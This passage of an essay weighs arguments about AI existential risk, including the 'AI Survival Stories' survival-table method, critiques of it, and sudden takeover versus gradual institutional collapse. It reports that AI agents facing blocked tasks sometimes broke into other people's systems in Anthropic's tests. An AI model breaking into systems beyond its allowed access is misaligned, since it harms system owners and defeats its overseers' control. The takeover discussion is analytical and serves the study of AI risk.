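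In a similar scenario in *AI Survival Stories*, a safeguard saves a small city in 2030, so nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. This scenario is a reason for caution only if losing the city would have led to a lasting ban. After the Hugging Face attack, companies paused and then mostly resumed, and Congress passed nothing. But the attack killed nobody, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond to a disaster.

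The argument also doesn't apply to every safety measure. A reader discussing the paper on the forum LessWrong objected that many people who fear AI mainly want to pause or stop its development, which would keep the climber near the ground.

### Testing the critics' case

Critics can also assume their conclusion by imagining a superintelligent AI that could defeat any off switch, which means entering 0 for oversight in the survival table. They still have to show that somebody is likely to build such a system, and that people would fail to stop the weaker systems that come before it.

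*AI Survival Stories* doesn't define powerful systems this way, but its case against oversight sometimes shifts to "arbitrarily powerful" systems, which would need arbitrarily reliable safeguards. No engineer could meet that standard for any technology.

According to Kate Vredenburgh's commentary, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, the method starts from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways out. Its inventors say that this puts the burden of proof on sceptics. Starting there may well expose gaps in a sceptic's thinking, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

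In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Leonard Dung warns that the method may overestimate the danger by missing ways we might survive, such as many AI systems keeping one another in check. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept in a reply that their figures are upper bounds, but doubt that the figures are far too high. They compare their method to estimating how likely a friend is to come to a party by listing the likely reasons he might not, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why guests stay at home but have no experience of surviving extremely powerful AI.

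In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc asks for a mechanism. Countries have conflicting goals, but that alone doesn't show they will destroy humanity. Someone who thinks they will should explain how, for instance by describing their nuclear weapons and who controls them. A wish for power doesn't show it either. A father needs some power to look after his children, but he doesn't always need more of it.

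The philosophers reply that countries deter one another because they have comparable strength, and people might not be able to match a far more powerful AI. They also say that their arguments are meant only to lower the probability that alignment succeeds. Both points are fair, but the first again depends on how powerful the AI is, and the second doesn't show how AI would destroy anyone.

A critic can describe how technology could cause harm without assuming an unbeatable machine. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with gradual damage to economic and political institutions, which builds up until some shock causes a collapse that people can't reverse. The gradual kind of danger is easier to investigate because researchers can look for signs of the damage before the collapse.

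Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for relying on parables and offering neither clear premises nor a theory that data could refute. Mechanize is an AI company with a stake in the debate, but it is reasonable to ask anyone who calls a technology dangerous in itself what evidence would count against that claim.

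A critic doesn't need an exact probability to refute the balance reply. If the possible loss is 100 times the possible benefit, the break-even probability is about 1 percent, so it is enough to show that the risk is somewhere between 2 and 20 percent. But the critic must show more than that a disaster is possible, because almost any technology could cause one somehow.

For AI agents, critics can already give a mechanism and a rough rate. Agents with a blocked or badly designed task sometimes break into other people's systems, and this happened in 6 of 141,006 runs in Anthropic's tests. That supports the charge that those agents were dangerous in themselves, but it doesn't show that AI will cause extinction. That claim needs its own mechanism and probability. A critic who can't give them and returns to Hugging Face instead is changing the subject, as Martin did with the electricity bill.
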